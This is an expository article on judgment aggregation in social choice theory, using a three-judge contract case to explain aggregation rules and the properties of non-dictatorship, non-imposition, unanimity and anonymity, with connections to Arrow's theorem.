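# Non-dictatorship, responsiveness, unanimity and anonymity in judgment aggregation

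## How a group's answers are combined

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions into one consistent set of answers. It is a branch of social choice theory, which also covers elections, and economists, philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists all work on it. Questions are connected when the answers to some limit the answers a person can sensibly give to others. For example, if the only tests for promotion are qualifications and experience, a committee that finds a candidate qualified and experienced cannot sensibly refuse the promotion. Earlier decisions can also limit later ones. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. These announcements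 limit what it can sensibly decide in September about cutting other spending.

A judgment aggregator is a rule for combining the members' answers into the group's answers. Theorists assess aggregators by their properties, including four basic ones. Non-dictatorship means that no single member's answers always prevail. Responsiveness means that the group's answers can change when the members' answers change, and its strong form means that the members can produce any consistent set of group answers. Unanimity means that if all members submit the same answers, the group adopts them. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who submitted which answers.

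### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the law. A plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract, and three judges hear the case. Let p stand for "there was a contract", q for "the defendant breached it" and d for "the defendant is liable". Legal doctrine ties the three together: d holds exactly when p and q both hold. That leaves a judge only four permissible combinations of answers:

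- {p, q, d}
- {p, not-q, not-d}
- {not-p, q, not-d}
- {not-p, not-q, not-d}

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, reads the third combination as the view that there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one. Without this reading, the combination looks odd, since nobody can breach a contract that does not exist.

Now suppose the judges answer like this.

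| Proposition | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (contract) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| q (breach) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| d (liable) | yes | no | no | no |

Each judge follows the doctrine, but the court violates it if it takes a majority vote on each question separately. It then finds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit attribute this to different judges forming the majorities. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for p, and judges 1 and 3 form the majority for q. Only judge 1 is in both majorities, and the other two judges outvote judge 1 on d.

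The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made the case famous, above all through *The One and the Many* (1993). They were concerned with the practical choice between two ways of deciding it. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant is not liable, but if it votes on the reasons and deduces the verdict from them, the defendant is liable. Lawyers call this clash between the two methods the doctrinal paradox. *The Many as One* (2004), by the same two scholars, returns to the example and lists the court's view on liability as "Y / N" in a table.

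In this small case, the failure occurs in only six of the 64 possible patterns of answers. Each of the three judges can give any of four permissible combinations, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. Majorities accept p and q but reject d only when one judge accepts all three propositions, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. These are the three answer sets in the table, and they can be assigned to the three judges in six ways.

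### Agendas, profiles and aggregators

An *issue* is a yes-or-no question for the group, expressed as a proposition and its negation, such as p and not-p. The *agenda* consists of all the issues the group must settle, together with the logical constraints between them. In the court's agenda, the issues are contract, breach and liability, and the legal doctrine linking them is a constraint that the judges don't vote on.

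Other agendas include the connection between propositions as an issue to vote on. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe 2007) describes a cabinet of three ministers who vote on whether current CO2 emissions lead to global warming (a), whether the country should reduce emissions (b), and whether b follows if a is true ("if a then b"). The first minister accepts all three propositions. The second accepts only a, and the third accepts only "if a then b". Majorities therefore accept a and "if a then b" but reject b, which is a logical contradiction even without a legal doctrine linking the propositions.

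A *rational judgment set*, J for short, answers every issue on the agenda and respects the constraints. The court's agenda has the four rational judgment sets in the list above. A *profile* is the list of the members' judgment sets, P = (J1, ..., Jn), with one entry for each of the n members. The table of the three judges corresponds to the profile

P = ({p, q, d}, {p, not-q, not-d}, {not-p, q, not-d}),

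which the literature uses so often that it deserves the name of the standard profile. An *aggregator* is a rule F that assigns to every profile one or more rational judgment sets as the group's result.

That last definition makes two demands. One, expressed by the words "every profile", is *universal domain*: the rule must produce a result whatever rational judgment sets the members submit. List and Pettit call this condition "scarcely contestable", because a procedure is hardly satisfactory if it works only for some profiles. They do discuss a way of relaxing it. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on each proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. Majority voting then reproduces the judgment set of the person in the middle, so a group that reached such an alignment through discussion would get a rational result. The three judges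 cannot form such a line. Judge 1 must stand at an end, being the only one who accepts d, but whichever judge stands next to judge 1 rejects either p or q, which the judges on both sides accept.

The definition also requires results to be rational. Majority voting on each issue is therefore not an aggregator for the court's agenda, because it fails to give a rational result in six profiles. Slavkovik calls it a "partial aggregator" for that reason. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, counts majority voting as an aggregator and treats consistency as a property that a rule may or may not have. The difference is only in terminology, but it can confuse readers who move between authors.

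### Four rules to test

Four rules, two of them plainly bad, are enough to show what the properties permit and forbid.

A *dictatorship* fixes one member in advance and returns that member's judgment set, whatever the others submit. If judge 1 is the dictator, F(P) is J1 for every P, and the standard profile yields {p, q, d}. The result is always rational because J1 is. List and Pettit consider dictatorship a serious way out of the paradox. They see a milder form of it in corporate bodies, where the directors have authority to keep the body from contradicting itself, though the shareholders can revolt.

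The *constant rule* returns the same rational judgment set for every profile, for example {not-p, not-q, not-d}. A court using this rule would dismiss every claim, however its judges voted. The rule's output is also always consistent, so consistency alone does not guarantee that a rule takes the votes into account.

*Premise-based majority* splits the agenda into premises and conclusions. The group takes a majority vote on each premise, then uses the constraints to derive the conclusions from the results. In the court case, the premises p and q each win by two votes to one, and d then follows from the doctrine. The standard profile therefore yields {p, q, d}, although two of the three judges reject d.

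The rule works here because the premises are logically independent, so the majority judgments on p and q are always consistent with each other. Slavkovik points out that no test on an agenda can identify which issues are the premises, so someone has to specify them with the problem. In the cabinet's case, a minister who is sure of the science and sure that the country should not reduce emissions may well reason backwards and reject the conditional. The opposite procedure, a vote on the conclusion alone, gives not-d for the standard profile but leaves p and q undecided. It is not an aggregator because it does not produce a complete judgment set.

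The *median rule* needs no such labels. It looks for the rational judgment sets that disagree least, in total, with what the members submitted. Let H(J, J') be the number of issues on which two judgment sets J and J' give different answers, a count that mathematicians call the Hamming distance. For each rational judgment set J the rule computes

H(J, J1) + H(J, J2) + ... + H(J, Jn)

and it returns every J for which this sum is smallest. The standard profile gives these figures.

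| Candidate result | Disagreements with judge 1 | With judge 2 | With judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, d} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {p, not-q, not-d} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {not-p, q, not-d} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {not-p, not-q, not-d} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's combination, {p, q, not-d}, has a total of 3, but it is not a candidate because it is not rational. Three candidates tie at 4, and the median rule returns all three.

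The median rule can also be run by choosing the candidate with the most support instead of the least disagreement. A candidate's score is the number of members who gave each of its answers, added up over all the issues. Three judges deciding three issues give nine individual answers, each of which agrees or disagrees with the candidate, so a total of 4 disagreements means a score of 5. With an odd number of members, the majority's answer on each issue has the higher score. If the majority answers form a rational set, that set therefore scores higher than any other, and the median rule returns it alone. For the three judges, this happens in 58 of the 64 profiles.

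Premise-based majority gives the majority's result in the same 58 profiles. In the other six it returns {p, q, d}, one of the three sets that tie under the median rule. So the two rules never really conflict with three judges, but they can with five. Suppose one judge submits {p, q, d}, two submit {p, not-q, not-d} and two submit {not-p, q, not-d}. Both premises win by three votes to two, so premise-based majority returns {p, q, d}, in which the defendant is liable. But the disagreements total 8 for {p, q, d}, 6 for each of the sets that two judges submitted, and 7 for the set that rejects everything. The median rule therefore returns a tie between {p, not-q, not-d} and {not-p, q, not-d}, and the defendant is not liable in either.

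The three-way tie depends on how the median rule measures disagreement. The rule gives each issue the same weight, and Slavkovik thinks it "highly arguable" whether that is the best measure. Judges 1 and 2 differ in substance only over whether there was a breach, but the median rule counts two disagreements because the doctrine then requires different verdicts. The geodesic distance instead counts the steps from one rational set to another, where each step goes to a set with no other rational set in between. By that measure, judge 1 is one step from each of the other judges, who are two steps from each other. The totals for the standard profile become 2, 3, 3 and 4, in the order of the table, so a rule of the same family that uses this distance selects {p, q, d} outright.

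### Ties

A *resolute* aggregator always returns exactly one judgment set. An *irresolute* aggregator may return several, which are tied as the group's answer. The dictatorship and the constant rule are resolute, and so is premise-based majority in the court case, as long as the number of judges is odd. If one of two judges accepts p, q and d and the other accepts only p, there is no majority on q. Slavkovik completes the rule for such cases by returning every rational set that agrees with the existing majorities. In this example, those sets are {p, q, d} and {p, not-q, not-d}. The median rule is irresolute even with an odd number of members, as the standard profile shows.

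An irresolute rule can leave several judgment sets tied, but a court must announce a single verdict, so such a rule often needs a tie-breaking mechanism. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, follow voting theory in treating an irresolute rule plus a tie-breaking mechanism as a resolute rule. The simplest mechanism is a fixed ranking of all the rational judgment sets, from which the group takes the highest-ranked of those that tie. The court would have to rank only four sets, but a group with twenty unconnected issues would have to rank more than a million. A ranking of single propositions is much shorter, but it may not break every tie. In the standard profile, for example, a preference for p over not-p removes only one of the three tied sets. The choice of mechanism can also change which properties the combined rule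 has, including anonymity. Slavkovik described good tie-breaking in judgment aggregation as an open problem.

### From courts to a general theory

The name of the subject goes back to Kornhauser and Sager (1986), *Unpacking the Court*. They noticed that theories of adjudication describe a single judge deciding alone, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels, and they set out to explain what the extra judges are for. They relied mainly on a distinction between preferences and judgments. When a parent lets three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf, the parent wants to know what the children want, and their wishes count for their own sake. When three stewards at a racecourse vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, the organisers want to know what happened. Two people can have different preferences without disagreeing about anything, but if their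 judgments differ, each must hold that at least one of them is wrong. Shared criteria for settling disputes are enough to make an answer "correct" in this sense, even if it is not correct in any deep philosophical sense. Kornhauser and Sager later proposed that judges should choose between voting on verdicts and voting on reasons case by case, in a "metavote" held after discussing such matters as whether the outcome or its rationale is more important.

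In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond the courts and called it the discursive dilemma. According to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, lawyers had worried about two methods giving different verdicts, whereas Pettit focused on the contradiction within the whole set of propositions that the group accepts. His version no longer divides these propositions into premises and conclusions. Mongin concedes that this may be a questionable simplification for law, where the division is meaningful. It clearly benefits a general theory, which can now cover any agenda.

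A year later, List and Pettit introduced the function from profiles to collective judgment sets and proved that no such function with universal domain can always give rational results while treating all members alike and all propositions alike. Parts of the mathematics were older. List and Puppe name as forerunners Guilbaud's 1966 logical restatement of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting, and work on combining yes-or-no evaluations by Wilson in 1975 and by Rubinstein and Fishburn in 1986.

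For about a decade, most of the research consisted of further impossibility theorems. Researchers then turned to particular rules that groups could use. Lang and colleagues describe this shift and offer their paper as a first compendium of the rules. Several research groups had invented the same rules at nearly the same time, and the median rule appears in the compendium under five names, including "prototype", "simple scoring rule" and "distance-based procedure". When the issues are comparisons between pairs of candidates and the comparisons must form a ranking, the median rule is the same as the older Kemeny rule from voting theory.

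### Properties for both kinds of rule

Slavkovik calls the resulting mismatch "somewhat paradoxical", because the impossibility theorems use properties defined for resolute aggregators, while most later rules are irresolute. As late as 2016, Endriss dealt with irresolute aggregators in a footnote.

Most of the old definitions refer to the group accepting a single proposition, so they have to be restated for rules that allow ties. Under the median rule, for example, two of the three tied sets for the court in the standard profile contain p and one contains not-p, so it is unclear whether the court accepts p. Issue unanimity requires that if all members give the same answer to an issue, the group gives that answer too. For a rule with ties, this could mean that the unanimous answer appears in every tied set or only in at least one, and theorists have defined and studied both versions. Monotonicity,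 the idea that extra support for a proposition should not hurt it, also has several possible readings. It could protect propositions that are in all the tied sets, or those that are in some, or it could require that the number of tied sets containing the proposition never falls.

Slavkovik tests whether a new definition is faithful to the old one by checking that the two agree whenever the rule returns a single set. This test rules out unfaithful definitions, but it does not show which to choose when more than one passes. Both versions of issue unanimity pass, for example, because "in every set" and "in at least one set" mean the same thing when there is only one set.

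As Slavkovik states them, non-dictatorship, responsiveness, unanimity and anonymity avoid the difficulty because each concerns the rule's output as a whole. A dictator is a member whose judgment set is the sole result in every profile. Non-imposition, the strong form of responsiveness, requires that for each rational J there is some profile P with F(P) = {J}. Set unanimity requires F(J, ..., J) = {J}. Anonymity requires F(P) = F(P') whenever P' lists the same judgment sets as P in a different order, whether the output is a single set or several tied sets. The first three definitions still involve a choice, because they require a judgment set to be the sole result and not just one of several tied results. For example, {p, q, d} is one of the tied results for the standard profile under the median rule, but this does not count as reaching it for non-imposition.

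## Non-dictatorship: no member's answers always prevail

A member i is a *dictator* if F(P) = {Ji} for every profile P, and an aggregator satisfies non-dictatorship if it has no dictator.

*Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) states the condition as follows: there is no member i such that, for every profile, the result is i's own set. A dictator must therefore be the same member in every profile. The claim that every profile has some member whose set is the result is much weaker, because that member can differ from one profile to another. For example, if two of the three judges submit {p, not-q, not-d}, a majority vote on each issue gives exactly that set. Both judges then match the result on everything, but neither is a dictator, since either could lose in another profile.

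The definition also relies on universal domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with Zelig, a man who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. In every profile that can arise, another member shares his ranking of the options, so his side always wins. He therefore counts as a dictator, although he only follows other people. If Zelig could hold any ranking, the other two would outvote him in some profiles, and he would not count as a dictator.

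### The most representative member

The most-representative-member rule has no dictator, even though, as Slavkovik explains, it chooses only among the sets that members submitted. Like the median rule, it returns the set with the fewest total disagreements, or several if they tie. Suppose two judges submit {p, not-q, not-d} and {not-p, q, not-d}. The median rule returns a three-way tie between these sets and {not-p, not-q, not-d}, which neither judge submitted. The most-representative-member rule returns only the two submitted sets.

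No member is a dictator. Suppose member i submits J and all the others submit J', which differs from J on h issues. The total for J' is h, because only member i disagrees with it, and the total for J is (n − 1)h. With three or more members, J' therefore wins alone. With two members, J and J' tie, so J is still not the sole result.

Endriss and Grandi proposed the rule in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (2014) because the median rule can be very hard to compute. In one of their examples, 41 people vote on three proposals, and the budget allows at most two. Twenty people want the second and third, ten want the first and third, and eleven want the first and second. Each proposal has a majority, but the group cannot afford all three. The rule picks the set that the twenty submitted, which has 42 disagreements with the voters, only one more than accepting all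 three proposals.

In *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*, Grandi and Endriss call a rule a *generalised dictatorship* if it copies some member's set of answers in each profile. A dictatorship is the special case in which the rule always copies the same member. They proved that generalised dictatorships are the only resolute rules that give rational results whatever constraints connect the issues. A group can therefore have this guarantee without letting the same member decide every time.

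Copying a fixed dictator can produce far more disagreements than copying the most representative member. Endriss and Grandi show that the most representative member's set always has less than twice the smallest possible number of disagreements, unless that number is zero. If eight members of a group of nine submit the same set and the dictator gives the opposite answer on every issue, the dictator's set has eight times as many disagreements as theirs.

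A variant of the rule measures representativeness differently, picking the member whose answers are closest to the majority's answers on the separate issues. In an example with 23 voters and five issues, this variant selects a set of answers that only two voters submitted, with 65 disagreements. The original rule selects two tied sets, each submitted by ten voters and each with 48 disagreements.

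### Weak dictators

When ties are possible, a member can have a weaker form of this power. A member i is a *weak dictator* if Ji is among the results in every profile, whether or not other sets tie with it. Every dictator is a weak dictator, and the converse holds for a resolute aggregator.

A rule can have many weak dictators but at most one dictator. Under the rule that returns every submitted set, F(P) = {J1, ..., Jn}, every member is a weak dictator, but none is a dictator, because the others can always add a different set to the results. For the standard profile, this rule gives the same three-way tie as the median rule. It is much less informative when opinion is lopsided, because it returns a tie even if 99 members submit one set and the hundredth submits another.

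Whether a weak dictator has an advantage depends on which other members are also weak dictators. A ban on weak dictators would exclude the rule that returns every submitted set, even though that rule treats all members alike. It would also exclude a rule that adds judge 1's set to the median rule's results. The ban is easier to justify in this second case, because only judge 1 can turn a clear defeat into a tie.

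Tie-breaking can turn a weak dictator into a dictator, or it can remove weak dictatorship. Suppose a rule returns every submitted judgment set. If the group breaks ties in favour of member 1, member 1 is a dictator. If it breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the judgment sets, the result is the highest-ranked set that anyone submitted, and nobody is a dictator or a weak dictator.

### Why theorists ask for so little

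The condition comes from Kenneth Arrow's work on preferences. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he contrasted voting and markets with choice by a dictator or by traditional rules such as a religious code. A dictatorship can be as consistent as a single person because it involves only one will. Arrow wanted to know whether methods that combine many people's wishes could be consistent too, so he excluded dictatorship, which he did not consider a collective method.

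Judgment aggregation needs the condition for the same reason. A dictatorship works for every profile, always gives a rational result and follows unanimous agreement. It also satisfies independence, which requires the group's answer to an issue to depend only on the members' answers to that issue. If dictatorships were allowed, finding a rule with these properties would be trivial.

Arrow's dictator is slightly less powerful than a dictator in judgment aggregation. When Arrow's dictator strictly prefers one option to another, so does society, but when the dictator is indifferent, other people may decide. In judgment aggregation, a rational judgment set includes an answer to every issue, so the dictator decides them all.

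Non-dictatorship is a very weak condition, which makes it useful in impossibility theorems. Such a theorem states that no rule meets all the conditions on a list, so it excludes more rules when the conditions are easier to meet. If a theorem required all members to have equal influence, a group could avoid the impossibility by giving its chair slightly more influence than the others. This change is not enough if the theorem requires only non-dictatorship, because every rule that meets the other conditions makes one person's answers always prevail. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, accordingly present weaker conditions as one of their improvements on an earlier theorem by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors.

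The same weakness is a drawback for a group choosing a rule. Non-dictatorship excludes rules that are almost certainly unacceptable, but it still allows rules that concentrate nearly all the power in one person.

### Power without dictatorship

**Near-dictatorship.** Suppose the court adopts judge 1's set unless all the other judges agree on a different one, in which case it adopts theirs. Judge 1 loses in 12 of the 64 profiles with three judges, and in only 12 of the 262,144 profiles with nine, but is not a dictator in either case. The rule needs at least three judges, because with two, judge 2 alone is "all the other judges" and becomes a dictator. A stronger condition excludes this rule by requiring that no member's set be the sole result in every profile in which the other members are divided.

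The **reshuffled one-person rule** applies a fixed reshuffling σ of the rational judgment sets to judge 1's answers, so F(P) = {σ(J1)}. For the court, σ might swap {p, q, d} with {not-p, not-q, not-d} and leave the other two sets alone. If judge 1 submits {p, q, d}, the court rejects all three propositions, so judge 1 is not a dictator by the definition. But judge 1 still controls the outcome, and can have the defendant held liable by submitting {not-p, not-q, not-d}, which the other judges cannot prevent. Of the 24 ways to arrange the court's four sets, 23 give a rule without a dictator.

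Zelig's preferences always match the result but do not control it, whereas judge 1 controls the result without always matching it. To exclude control by one person, a condition has to refer to what the result depends on. It must require that, for every member i, there are two profiles in which i submits the same set but the results differ. This also excludes the constant rule, whose result depends on nobody.

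A member can be a dictator on one issue without being a dictator overall. If judge 1 decides whether there was a contract, judge 2 decides whether there was a breach, and the doctrine settles liability, the court returns {p, not-q, not-d} for the standard profile. Neither judge is a dictator overall, since each can be overruled on the issue the other decides, but judge 3 has no influence. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, define a dictator on a proposition p as a member whose answer on p is always the group's answer. If the rule allows ties, every tied set must contain that member's answer. Under the corresponding condition, no issue may have a dictator.

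Christoff and Grossi study voting systems in which members can pass their vote on an issue to someone else. If all the other judges pass their votes on the breach to judge 2, judge 2 decides that issue. This alone does not make judge 2 a dictator on it, because the others could have kept their votes.

Under an **oligarchy**, as Dietrich and List define it, the group accepts exactly those propositions that all the members of some fixed subgroup, the oligarchs, accept. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one oligarch. When oligarchs disagree on an issue, the group has no answer, so the result may be incomplete. An *oligarchy with a default* uses an answer fixed in advance for such issues.

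Suppose judges 1 and 2 are the oligarchs and the default answer is "no" on every issue. In the standard profile they agree only on p, so the court returns {p, not-q, not-d}. Neither is a dictator, because each can block the other's "yes". However, the default has to fit the constraints. If it were "yes" and the oligarchs submitted {p, not-q, not-d} and {not-p, q, not-d}, the court would accept p and q but reject d.

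Dietrich and List also define a weaker kind of oligarchy, which covers the version with a default. A subgroup is *decisive* if the group accepts every proposition that all the subgroup's members accept. If one decisive subgroup is contained in all the others, its members are the oligarchs. When three people take a majority vote on each issue, any two of them are decisive, but no pair is contained in the others, so there are no oligarchs. *Non-oligarchy* requires that there be no oligarchs, which excludes even rules under which every member is one. Someone who objects only to ignoring part of the group can restrict the ban to oligarchies that leave somebody out.

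A member has a *veto* on a proposition if the result contains it only when that member accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related arrangement for preferences, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called a liberum veto oligarchy. Under this arrangement, society never strictly prefers one option to another if any oligarch strictly prefers the opposite.

A member can have a veto without being an oligarch. For example, the court could use premise-based majority but adopt judge 1's set whenever the majority would find the defendant liable and judge 1 would not. With three judges, premise-based majority finds the defendant liable in 16 of the 64 profiles, and judge 1 blocks that finding in seven of them. But judge 1 cannot force a finding of liability, because the other two can outvote judge 1 on the premises. A dictator on an issue has a veto on both the proposition and its negation.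 Requiring that no member has a veto on any proposition excludes all these cases.

The table applies the five stronger conditions to a court of three judges. "Yes" means the rule has the feature in the column heading and so violates the condition that forbids that feature.

| Rule | One judge always beats a divided opposition | One judge controls the result | Dictator on an issue | Oligarchy | Veto |
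|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Near-dictatorship | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Reshuffled one-person rule | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge 1 decides p, judge 2 decides q | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judges 1 and 2 as oligarchs, default "no" | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 1 can block liability | no | no | no | no | yes |

A ban on vetoes excludes four of the six rules, but not the two that give judge 1 the most power short of dictatorship. Under the near-dictatorship, the other judges can impose any proposition on judge 1 by all submitting the same set. Under the reshuffled one-person rule, judge 1 has no veto because the court can accept propositions that judge 1's submitted set rejects, even if judge 1 wanted those propositions accepted.

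## Responsiveness and non-imposition: every answer must be reachable

Non-imposition requires every rational judgment set J to be *reachable*, meaning that F(P) = {J} for at least one profile P. The constant rule fails because it reaches only one set.

Slavkovik calls this property "responsiveness" and cites work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who use that name for a different condition. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2005), Dietrich and List call a rule responsive if, for every contingent proposition p on the agenda, the group accepts p for one profile and does not accept it for another. A proposition is contingent if neither it nor its negation is a contradiction. They kept this wording in the 2007 published version, where they use the condition to help prove a theorem about manipulation. The name *propositionwise responsiveness* distinguishes this condition from non-imposition.

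The definition assumes that the rule returns a single set. For a rule with ties, the natural reading is that the group accepts p when every tied set contains p. The agenda contains not-p whenever it contains p, so the condition applies to both. If the group's results are consistent, it does not accept p when it accepts not-p. Propositionwise responsiveness therefore requires only that the group accept each proposition for at least one profile.

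### Whole sets and single propositions

Non-imposition implies propositionwise responsiveness if members can rationally answer each issue either way. Under this assumption, for any proposition p, some rational judgment set J contains p and another, J', contains not-p. By non-imposition, there are profiles P and P' with F(P) = {J} and F(P') = {J'}. The group therefore accepts p for P but not for P'.

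The proof depends on its assumption. Suppose both parties concede that there was a contract, so p becomes a constraint. The only rational judgment sets left are {p, q, d} and {p, not-q, not-d}. A rule that can produce both satisfies non-imposition, but no rule can make the court reject p, because both sets contain it.

The converse is false. For the three judges, a *two-output rule* returns {p, q, d} if a majority accepts d and {not-p, not-q, not-d} otherwise. Each proposition is in one output and its negation is in the other, so the rule is propositionwise responsive. Yet it never returns {p, not-q, not-d} or {not-p, q, not-d}. Even if all three judges agree that there was a contract and no breach, the court finds that there was no contract. The rule returns {p, q, d} for the ten of the 64 profiles in which at least two judges submit that set, and {not-p, not-q, not-d} for the other 54.

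If two rational judgment sets disagree on every issue, a rule that can produce only those two still satisfies propositionwise responsiveness. With twenty unconnected issues, for example, two reachable sets can be enough for that condition, while non-imposition requires all 1,048,576 rational sets to be reachable.

On some agendas, a group that can accept each proposition can also reach every rational set. Suppose a committee must appoint exactly one of three candidates, and the issues are whether to appoint the first, the second and the third. For each candidate, only one rational set includes appointing that candidate, so a committee that can accept each of the three propositions can reach all three rational sets.

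Whether an aggregation rule is responsive can also depend on how the agenda treats the doctrine that links the issues. For the court, the doctrine is a constraint. In Dietrich and List's example, a university committee grants tenure exactly when a candidate is good at both teaching and research, and this tenure rule is a proposition that members can reject. But Dietrich and List define premise-based voting so that the committee accepts the tenure rule even if every member rejects it, so premise-based voting is not responsive by their own definition.

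Dietrich and List also define *weak responsiveness*, which requires only that the rule is not constant. Their example of a rule that meets this condition but not the stronger one, adapted to the court, takes a majority vote on p and fixes not-q and not-d in advance. Half of the 64 profiles give {p, not-q, not-d} and half give {not-p, not-q, not-d}. The judges decide whether there was a contract, but no plaintiff can win. Conclusion-based voting, which decides only the verdict, is also only weakly responsive, because the group never accepts any premise. Dietrich and List call non-responsive rules "usually unattractive", but allow that conclusion-based voting may be acceptable where the group needs no view on the premises.

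### Citizens' sovereignty

Consulting people is pointless if the result is fixed in advance. This idea motivates Arrow's condition of citizens' sovereignty, which appears in his 1950 article and in the first edition of his book a year later. Arrow calls a rule for combining preferences *imposed* if, for some options x and y, society ranks x at least as high as y whatever people prefer. Under such a rule, he writes, "some preferences are taboo", in that society cannot prefer y to x even if everyone does.

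The extreme case is a rule that gives the same social ranking for every profile. Arrow associates it with the Platonic view that philosophical inquiry can discover an objective social good, independent of what individuals desire. People have used this view to justify government by a religious or secular elite, though Arrow adds that it does not have to lead to such government.

His objection needs some adjustment to apply to judgments. Whether the defendant breached the contract is independent of what the judges would like, but even a believer in objective answers has no reason to favour an imposed result, because nobody knows the right answer before hearing the case and the judges' opinions are evidence about it. A rule that cannot return {p, not-q, not-d} is wrong in every case where that set is correct. The two-output rule may still get the verdict right in such a case, but it gives a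 false reason for it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will rely on the court's reasons later.

Arrow's condition applies to pairs of options, not whole rankings, so it is closer to propositionwise responsiveness than to what Slavkovik calls non-imposition. Suppose society adopts the ranking x, y, z if a majority prefers x to z, and z, y, x otherwise. In every pair, either option can be ranked above the other, so the rule is not imposed in Arrow's sense. But society can reach only two of the six possible tie-free rankings, just as the court can reach only two of its four judgment sets under the two-output rule.

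Arrow allowed a society to impose some of its choices. His theorem needs only three options among which no pairwise choice is fixed in advance. In judgment aggregation, a group can rule out a result without violating non-imposition by adding a constraint that makes the result irrational. The constraint then applies to the members' own judgment sets too. Under an imposed rule, by contrast, members may submit a judgment set that the group can never adopt, even if they all submit it.

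In the 1950 article, non-imposition works together with two other conditions. Positive association says that if an option rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, it does not lose its place above any other option in society's ranking. Independence says that society's choice between two options depends only on people's preferences between those two. Arrow combines the three as follows:

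1. By non-imposition, there is a profile for which society prefers x to y.
2. Move x to the top of everyone's ranking. By positive association, society still prefers x to y.
3. Everyone now prefers x to y. By independence, society must prefer x to y in every other profile in which everyone does.

The conclusion is the Pareto condition, which says that if everyone prefers x to y, so does society. The second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (Arrow 1963) keeps the text of the first and adds a commentary in which the Pareto condition replaces both positive association and non-imposition. With this change, the theorem also covers rules under which added support can hurt an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this later version.

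The Pareto condition is stronger than non-imposition alone. A rule that reverses voter 1's ranking allows society to prefer any option to any other, but it also makes society prefer y to x when everyone prefers x to y. In judgment aggregation too, a unanimity condition implies non-imposition, but not the other way round.

### Four profiles out of 64

Non-imposition is a weak condition. Each of the court's four judgment sets must be the outcome of at least one of the 64 profiles, so four profiles are enough to satisfy it, and the rule can do anything in the other 60. For example, the court could return {not-p, not-q, not-d} unless all three judges submit the same set, in which case it adopts theirs. This rule dismisses the claim in 63 profiles and finds the defendant liable in one. With nine judges, four profiles out of 262,144 would still be enough.

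Suppose a rule's result for each of the 64 profiles is picked at random, with the four sets equally likely. The probability that a particular set is never picked is (3/4)^64, so the probability of missing at least one set is about 4 × (3/4)^64, or one in 25 million. A rule chosen this way, with no rationale, is therefore almost certain to satisfy non-imposition.

The four profiles need not give sensible results. Under a *reversed premise rule*, the court adopts the opposite of the majority's answer on each premise and derives the verdict from those answers. Each of the four sets is the result in exactly 16 profiles, but if all three judges submit {p, q, d}, the court finds neither a contract nor a breach.

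A dictatorship also satisfies non-imposition. If Judge 1 is the dictator, the court adopts whichever of the four sets Judge 1 submits. Non-imposition requires only that each set be the result of some profile, so it doesn't matter that the other two judges have no influence. The constant rule has no dictator but violates non-imposition, so neither non-dictatorship nor non-imposition implies the other.

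Tie-breaking can make more sets reachable, and it never makes a reachable set unreachable. A set that is the sole result for some profile remains reachable because that profile has no tie to break. If a rule declares all four sets tied in every profile, no set is reachable, but all four become reachable if the court breaks the tie in favour of judge 1's set.

### Stronger demands on the members' influence

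A more demanding condition is that **each member sometimes makes a difference**. For every member i, there must be two profiles that differ only in i's judgment set and have different results. This excludes a dictatorship in any group of two or more. It does not guarantee non-imposition, since the two-output rule satisfies it. Under that rule, a judge decides the result whenever exactly one of the other two accepts d, which happens in six of the 16 combinations of sets that the others can submit. It also does not guarantee even roughly equal influence, since every judge sometimes makes a difference under the near-dictatorship, which adopts judge 1's set unless all the others agree on a different one.

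Dietrich and List's version of **monotonicity** requires that if the group accepts p, it must still accept p when one more member accepts it and the others submit the same sets as before. The constant rule satisfies this trivially because its output never changes. The reversed premise rule violates it, since a judge who switches to accepting p can create a majority for p and so make the court reject it. Monotonicity and non-imposition are therefore independent.

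Versions of monotonicity differ in which answers the member may change. Dietrich and List allow the member's other answers to change at the same time. In Slavkovik's *issue monotonicity*, the member changes only the answer on p. This version places no restriction on the court's answer on liability (d), because no judge can rationally change an answer on d without also changing one on p or q. In Slavkovik's *set monotonicity*, a member switches to the group's whole judgment set, and the result must stay the same. The one-person rule that swaps {p, q, d} with {not-p, not-q, not-d} violates this condition. If judge 1 accepts all three propositions, the court rejects them all, and if judge 1 then adopts the court's judgments, the court accepts them all.

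Dietrich and List adapt Arrow's argument to show that even propositionwise responsiveness implies issue unanimity when combined with monotonicity and independence. They start from a profile for which the group accepts p and replace the members' judgment sets one at a time with those from a profile in which everyone accepts p. The group still accepts p after each replacement, by monotonicity if the member newly accepts p and by independence if the member already accepted it.

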